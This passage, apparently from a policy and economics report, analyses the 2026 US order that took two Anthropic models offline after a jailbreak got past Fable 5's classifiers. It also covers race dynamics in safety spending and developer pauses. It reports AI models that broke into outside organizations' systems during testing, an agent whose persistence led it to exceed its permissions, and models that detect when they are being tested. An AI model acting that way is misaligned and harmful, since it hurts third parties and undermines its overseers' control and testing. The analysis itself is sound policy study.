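Parliament could give that power to another agency and leave AISI as a tester that developers trust. This would keep some, but probably not all, of the benefits of voluntary access, because developers would have a reason to show AISI less if its findings could lead to a ban. The government would then also need a legal right to see the models.

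## A test case: the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Officials acted about a day after hearing of a problem, and they reversed the decision 18 days later. The evidence was disputed, and they had no law written for the purpose.

### From release to shutdown and back

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and repairing flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

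Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

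At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. By about 10 pm the company had switched both off for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organizations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that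 Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happens.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It can publish a general rule, or it can tell one company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect at once. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

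Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered customers in France, foreign students in California and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company shut off access for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The June 26 letter was easier to obey because it listed permitted organizations and extended the permission to their foreign employees.

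Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal, mainly because nobody had settled whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

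Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the legal authority plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

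### How strong was the evidence?

The government and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic, and from unnamed officials. Anthropic's comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Government | Anthropic |
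|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak allowed | Use of the model as a cyberweapon | Finding a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| The company's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It explained that other models could do the same things |
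| Reason for the order | A last resort | A misunderstanding |

Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but some outsiders also thought the danger was exaggerated. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Freifeld of Reuters reported that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Many of them protect software for a living, so they also had an interest in getting the model back.

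Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with the same jailbreak, since a jailbreak that unlocks easy tasks might also unlock harder ones. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error, and that the jailbreak got only into this margin. Testing the jailbroken Fable on well-defended software would help check this, by showing whether it finds flaws that weaker models miss.

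Officials may have had other evidence. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks.

The government also had an older grievance. It had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos Preview, the earlier model, and Anthropic added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for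 emergency export controls before Fable's release. If so, the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

### Who made the judgement?

The government had people who could test the models. Anthropic says that US officials, AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. The company's sources told Axios only that officials had known the release date and not objected.

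CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, seems to have had little say in the decision. Its director had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI was responsible for assessments. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but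 an "is informed" letter doesn't need their agreement.

Kessler and Transformer could both be right if CAISI measured the model's abilities and more senior people decided what to do about them. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the order. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so the only public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

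### Were the benefits weighed, and did the remedy fit?

In the letters and testimony that became public, officials discussed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, but not the harm the shutdown would cause. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports the open letter's argument that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Officials had apparently accepted part of this argument by June 26, when they let US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again.

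To justify the shutdown, officials would have needed to believe that it would reduce the expected damage from attacks by at least as much as it cost users. Suppose, as an invented example, that losing the models cost users $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, and that officials feared an attack causing $10 billion of damage. The shutdown was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that attack by at least 3.6 percentage points. If attackers could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, switching off Fable would barely lower the chance of an attack, however likely it was. The case for the shutdown therefore depends on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, which the two sides disputed.

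A short shutdown is much easier to justify. With the same figures, two days to examine Amazon's report would have cost $40 million, which would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points. A shutdown was also reversible at any time, unlike a successful attack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* similarly argues in the government's favour that the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This argument supports the decision on the first evening better than it supports continuing the shutdown for the next two and a half weeks.

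The order was also a poor response to a jailbreak. It left American criminals free to use Fable, and they lost access only because Anthropic shut down more than the order required. It shut trusted partners out of Mythos 5, although they were supposed to have fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. It also barred foreign staff at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. These choices make more sense if officials mainly feared that foreign governments would get access to the model.

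The obvious remedy for a faulty safeguard is to make the company repair it. Sacks says that officials first asked Amodei to do this or withdraw the model. If so, Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing Fable for a few days. But if Anthropic is right about the 90 minutes, it had no time for a repair, since the new classifier took roughly two weeks. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

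Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no developer knows how to build them, so a regulator who applied that standard consistently would have to block every frontier model. Anthropic has since proposed to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack; and
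- how easily others can find it.

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. All four have a commercial interest in where the line falls, but even an imperfect scale would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about.

### A private letter

The Commerce Department didn't publish its order, and the public learned of it from Anthropic and leaks. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Freifeld, who saw a copy, reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could have named a danger without explaining how the models create it.

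On June 18 four House members, from both parties, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked who had tested the models, what the evidence was, whether the department had applied the same standard to other developers, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted. Other companies needed those answers too, because the letter to Anthropic was secret and they could not learn from it what to avoid. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists all 12 questions.

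The department could have published its criteria without helping any attacker. Its secrecy also made it easier to suspect that the order was political. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

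### OpenAI's gentler treatment

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar abilities. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes it as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI showed the model to the government before release, and two White House offices asked the company to release it to a small group first. The preview began on June 26 with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

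This process was better in some ways, because testing came before the general release and no customers lost a product they already relied on. But the government still published no criteria, and the two sides described its role differently. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that no permission was "required or granted" for the later general release. A week earlier Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

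OpenAI called its delay voluntary, but agreed to it two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

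Favouritism could explain the difference in treatment, but so could timing. OpenAI approached the government before releasing its model, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. An administration official had also told Axios that no other model then on the market was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first.

### How far one case can go

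The government stopped a model about a day after Jassy's warning, so officials can sometimes act quickly even when legislation is slow. But they used an old law written to keep goods and knowledge from reaching foreigners. It gave them no way to order a repair, and it didn't require them to compare the model with others already on sale. More expertise alone wouldn't have fixed the process, because the government already had skilled testers and made little use of them.

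Nobody can tell whether the order prevented an attack, because we can't observe what attackers would have done with Fable during those 18 days. Officials may have had secret evidence that justified their actions, and a hasty decision can still be right. The case is also a poor guide to governments in general, because this administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. A regulator with published criteria and a duty to give reasons might have handled the same warning differently.

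## Racing and external harm: do developers spend too little on safety?

Government judgement would matter less if developers already took enough care on their own. Economists give two reasons to expect that they don't. A developer bears only part of the harm it causes, and it may lose business to rivals while it takes precautions. Either problem can occur without the other. A monopolist has no rivals, but other people can still bear the harm from its accidents. Companies that would all suffer in a disaster may still take too few precautions because they fear losing business to each other.

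### A developer with no rivals

Choi and colleagues start with a single firm that must decide when to release a technology that may be dangerous. If the technology is safe, the firm earns a profit and consumers gain something beyond what they pay. If it is dangerous, the firm pays for part of the harm (its liability) and other people bear the rest. The firm decides as society would only if

unpaid harm / liability = consumer benefit / profit

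Suppose, as an invented example, that a safe product would bring the firm $10 million and consumers $30 million. A disaster would do $200 million of harm, of which the firm would pay $5 million. If p is the chance of disaster, the two calculations are:

| Whose gains and losses count | Release is worthwhile if | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's | (1 − p) × 10 > p × 5 | 2/3 |
| Society's | (1 − p) × 40 > p × 200 | 1/6 |

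At an even chance of disaster, the firm expects to make $2.5 million, while society expects to lose $80 million.

The unpaid harm here is 39 times the liability, but the consumer benefit is only three times the profit. Raising the liability to $50 million would make both ratios 3 and lower the highest risk the firm would accept to 1/6. Charging the firm a quarter of the total harm is enough because it collects only a quarter of the total benefit. If it had to pay the full $200 million, it would refuse any risk above about 5% and withhold products that are worth having.

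Choi and colleagues study the timing of releases and leave spending on safety to later research, but their example can be extended to cover it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $2.4 million to society, which avoids 1% of the $200 million harm and keeps 1% of the $40 million benefit. It is worth only $150,000 to the firm, or $600,000 if the liability is $50 million, so the firm won't buy it in either case. A liability that produces the right release decision can therefore leave safety spending too low, because the firm pays the whole cost of the precaution and receives only a quarter of the gain.

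### Adding a rival

We can isolate the effect of racing by keeping the liability at $50 million, so that a lone firm would time its release correctly. Suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The firm can release it now and sell it for two periods if it proves safe, or spend the first period on tests that are certain to reveal any danger. A lone firm would expect $6 million from releasing now and $8 million from testing first, so it would test.

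Now suppose that two firms have such similar technology that either both products are safe or both are dangerous. If they release together, they split the sales and the liability equally. If one goes first and its product is safe, it keeps 80% of the market when the other arrives. Each firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
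| Firm tests first | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Firm releases now | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each makes $3 million instead of the $4 million it would have made if both had tested. Society's expected gain falls from $32 million to $24 million. In a race to the bottom like this one, every firm cuts safety to keep up and all of them end up worse off. It happens here even though the firms have to pay for harm to outsiders.

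The result depends on the first-mover advantage, the extra market share that goes to whoever releases first:

| Share the first firm keeps | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| 60% | Both test first |
| 70% | Both test first or both release now, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 80% | Both release now |

In the middle row, each firm will wait only if it trusts the other to wait too. If that trust is missing, they may race, and Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait would prevent it, but at 80% each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

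They give several reasons why the advantage may be large in AI. Early users supply data that improves the product, and they find it harder to leave once an AI agent has learned their habits. A developer can also use its best model to build the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). If that figure is even roughly right, a lead in AI can help a company get further ahead before it sells anything.

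A race is also more likely when rival firms use similar technology. If one firm's model is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm should expect to share the market later and has more to gain from starting early. Frontier developers use similar methods, which suggests the effect could be substantial.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose that going first brings no lasting advantage, and that the tests catch only 80% of dangerous products. A release is now more informative than a test, and the rival can watch the outcome for free:

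| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Firm releases now | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Each firm wants the other to try the market, so neither does. Together they make $4.4 million instead of the $6 million they would make by releasing now, and society's expected gain is $17.6 million instead of $24 million.

This is a problem only when early harm is limited and the firm can withdraw the product, as Choi and colleagues assume. The example also seems to fit frontier companies poorly, since they believe being first is worth a great deal. When OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026, they said it was because their safeguards were not ready.

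### Racing when nobody expects to gain

The firms in these examples expected a profit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that may race even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, no matter which one caused it.

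The economists found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also found that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms above a critical market size, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

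A toy model, much simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. Each of n firms divides one unit of effort between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the effort spent on speed. The fraction of effort that the winner put into speed is the chance of disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 1, so

firm's expected payoff = chance that it wins safely − chance that anyone's win ends in disaster

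If each firm picks the best speed for itself, given what the others are doing, they all settle on the same fraction:

speed = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Speed, and so chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects to lose by racing. In a race of five, each firm's expected payoff is −0.14, but a firm that quits while the other four carry on expects −0.27. If all five held their speed to 5%, each would expect to gain 0.14. An agreement to do so would be hard to keep, because a firm that secretly raised its speed to 20% would roughly double its own payoff.

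Fear of a worse disaster makes firms slow down, but not by enough to offset the greater damage. If a disaster is ten times as bad, five firms cut their speed from 29% to about 7%. The chance of disaster falls by three-quarters while the damage rises tenfold, so each firm's expected payoff falls to −0.49. This could help explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and keep building. It could also explain why they ask for rules, since a careful firm doesn't fall behind if its rivals face the same limit.

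The toy model leaves out any benefit from getting AI sooner, so a lone firm would spend nothing on speed. It also fixes each firm's resources. In the full model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra money may make the race safer by letting them pay for more safety as well as more speed.

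Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds that two competitors can be the worst case. In its model, players compete on the strength of what they build, and the danger depends on the most reckless player. A small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players, so each player gains less from taking slightly more risk. This gain is proportional to (n − 1)/n² for n players, which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

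The two models also differ on what one careful company can achieve. In the 2026 model, a developer that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. In Polborn's earlier model, a player more cautious than its most reckless rival gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. The earlier model seems closer to the cyber incidents of 2026, since any developer can lose control of an agent whether or not it is ahead. The later model better fits a single breakthrough after which only the winner's precautions matter. Neither model gives good reason to think that merging two AI companies, or creating another, would by itself reduce the danger.

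### Signs of too little care

During 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

| Disclosed | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Claude had hacked three organizations, which the company found by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
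| August 5 | Meta | A model hacked another company during a security test by an outside firm |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

These are direct external harms, because the victims had not bought the models and had no part in the tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". Such mistakes look cheap to avoid, since checking a network connection costs very little compared with training a frontier model. They are better evidence of too little care than an escape through a previously unknown flaw, which even a careful company might have missed.

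In August, OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then made monitoring mandatory for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI had the means to monitor more widely but did so only after its agents had attacked outsiders, though the reason may simply be that it misjudged where the danger was.

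### Promises under pressure

One useful test is to compare the commitments a company made before a race intensified with what it later finds convenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it built a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, after its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not include the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that Anthropic had originally promised.

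Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. It also applied the stronger third-level protections to the new model. The company therefore kept the part of its promise that directly concerned this release, but dropped a part meant to prepare it for the next one. It could do this without anyone's permission because it had written the policy itself.

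In February 2025, Anthropic was rushing to keep pace with rivals, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help people create bioweapons. It counts in the company's favour that the warning reached its chief executive, but little time remained before the release for any changes that required much work.

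Amodei, however, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure the technology was safe. OpenAI then released ChatGPT first. This is Amodei's own account, but it is easy to believe that letting a rival define the market hurt Anthropic commercially.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but continued smaller runs and tests. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

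OpenAI had also slowed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical. OpenAI had spent weeks improving its safeguards, which may have justified the release. But it was also rewriting the framework at the time, so outsiders could not easily judge the release against a fixed standard.

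A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. On September 28 it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new version had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

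A firm that cared only about being first would not have held the model back, but OpenAI had reasons besides conscience to do so. It acted a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to answer for its products. It had also been losing safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit group, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their willingness to resign gives a company a reason to avoid some external harm.

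### Anthropic's delay and the response of rivals

In mid-August, just before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But by November it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

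Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, and that smaller research projects will continue meanwhile. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better. After training a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to develop successors.

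Six weeks is a small part of a model's development, but it matters in a close race. Amodei says the leading American developers are often a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks gives up almost half of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly and that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in the preceding months.

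Google, meanwhile, was releasing models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A developer that slowed down in the autumn of 2026 therefore could not rely on all its competitors to do the same. The number of releases is weak evidence of how well Google tested each model, though, and frequent small updates can be safer than occasional large ones.

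Anthropic's delay may not have been a response to OpenAI's pauses, since incidents of their own had frightened both companies and politicians were pressing both. The delay is therefore limited evidence that one firm's restraint encourages restraint in others. OpenAI's first pause was also a weak commitment, because it was short and outsiders could not verify it.

Amodei has a more hopeful theory, which he calls a "race to the top". Once a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, job candidates and sometimes customers start asking other companies for it. He says rivals become more interested in a practice after a few candidates have turned them down over it. The newsletter thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which gives others a reason to hurry. A company could set a good example without being in the lead. Both effects are probably real, but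 nobody has measured which is larger.

### How much do they spend?

None of these disclosures gives a developer's safety spending as a share of its whole budget. The most precise figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). That is substantial, but the 20% applies only to monitored inference, so the increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If monitored inference made up 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6%.

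Anthropic's figure of more than 100 people is similarly hard to judge without knowing how many already worked on safety, or how many of the new assignments are permanent. Some of the work would also serve Anthropic's own interests. Stronger security around a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, protects the public from anyone who might steal them, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company would buy much of it even if it ignored everyone else's interests. Spending to stop customers from misusing a model is better evidence of concern for outsiders.

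The record indicates that several developers skipped inexpensive precautions before the summer of 2026, and that they could afford to spend much more on safety once they decided to. A larger budget would not prove that spending is now sufficient, because nobody knows how much risk each extra dollar removes.

Many of the developers' own staff doubt that their companies spend enough on safety. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many employees questioned whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

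OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic as saying that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The anonymous sources are not a representative sample, because worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones. Still, these sources know the unreleased models and have a financial interest in their employers' success. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that the organization "constantly" faced pressures to set aside what mattered most. Choi and colleagues cite the letter as a sign that even a company known for caution faces such pressure.

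### Do customers reward safety?

Competition may also encourage safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release better models has given developers a strong incentive to make them behave as intended. That incentive comes most obviously from customers, since a business will not trust its accounts to an agent that lies about its work.

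Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour in realistic conversations with a model. Another model then scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. If competition simply caused companies to neglect safety, the scores should have risen.

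The trend is real evidence, but it has weaknesses. Jan Leike of Anthropic welcomed Petri as a measure on which developers could improve. But a company that trains towards a test may produce models that are merely good at the test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to Rinehart, xAI did not share in the progress, so competition did not push every developer to improve. In April 2026, before any of the four developers had disclosed a break-in, Rinehart also warned that the trend might not continue after the next large jump in capability.

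More importantly, customers have a reason to pay for protection against only some harms:

| Harm | Would customers push the developer to prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A model lies to its user or ruins the user's work | Yes, if they notice |
| A model flatters its user into a bad decision | Only partly, since many people enjoy flattery |
| An agent breaks into another company to finish its user's task | Only if they expect to share the blame |
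| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The criminal wants the help, and other customers may never hear of it |
| A model escapes while its developer is testing it | Hardly, because nobody has bought it yet |

Rinehart's argument is strongest in the first row and gets weaker further down, as more of the harm falls on outsiders. GPT-6.1 Astra shows how serving customers can conflict with protecting outsiders. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a task is difficult, but such an agent is also more likely to exceed its permissions. Safeguards against misuse can even drive customers away. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked harmless coding requests more often, so it inconvenienced honest programmers while mostly benefiting other people.

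Market discipline is weakest inside a developer's own systems, because customers can refuse to buy a product that seems unsafe but cannot influence a model the company never sells. The models that broke into other organizations in 2026 did so during testing, and some developers may keep their strongest future models for internal use.

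## Short horizons in capital markets: a separate distortion?

Short-termism means giving later costs and benefits less weight than the decision-maker's own long-run interest warrants. A short-termist company hurts its own shareholders in the long run, whether or not it hurts anybody else. Companies can race, or harm outsiders, without anyone being short-sighted, though critics of AI companies often blame "short-term market incentives".

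### A precaution that pays off in five years

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million now and prevents a loss of $3 million in five years. A firm that discounts the future at a yearly rate r values the measure at

value today = loss the firm avoids / (1 + r)⁵

At a discount rate of 8%, the measure is worth $2.04 million, so the firm should buy it. At 30%, it is worth only $0.81 million, and the firm refuses. The break-even rate is about 25%.

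| Firm | Value of the measure to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (8%), bears the whole loss | $2.04 million | Buys |
| Impatient (30%), bears the whole loss | $0.81 million | Refuses |
| Patient, bears a tenth of the loss | $0.20 million | Refuses |
| Impatient, bears a tenth of the loss | $0.08 million | Refuses |

An outsider who sees a firm refuse to buy the measure can't tell whether the firm is impatient or expects others to bear most of the loss. The two problems need different remedies. A firm that bears only a tenth of the loss would still refuse if its investors were more patient. Charging an impatient firm for all the harm isn't enough either, because it would buy the measure only if a regulator charged it about 124% of the harm.

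A high discount rate is sometimes correct. If there is a 20% chance each year that new technology makes the measure useless, the measure is worth only $0.67 million at an 8% discount rate, and refusing it is sensible. If 20% is instead the yearly chance that the firm goes bankrupt, its owners will refuse for the same reason, but the victims will still suffer the loss, so this is another case of external harm.

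Impatience also matters much less when the harm comes soon. If the loss were one year away, the measure would be worth $2.31 million even at 30%. Models broke into other organizations in 2026 while their developers were still testing them, so even a very impatient firm would have wanted to prevent the break-ins if it expected to pay for the damage. Short-termism better explains why firms neglect work with distant benefits, such as research on controlling models that nobody has built yet.

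### Cutting long-term spending to look profitable

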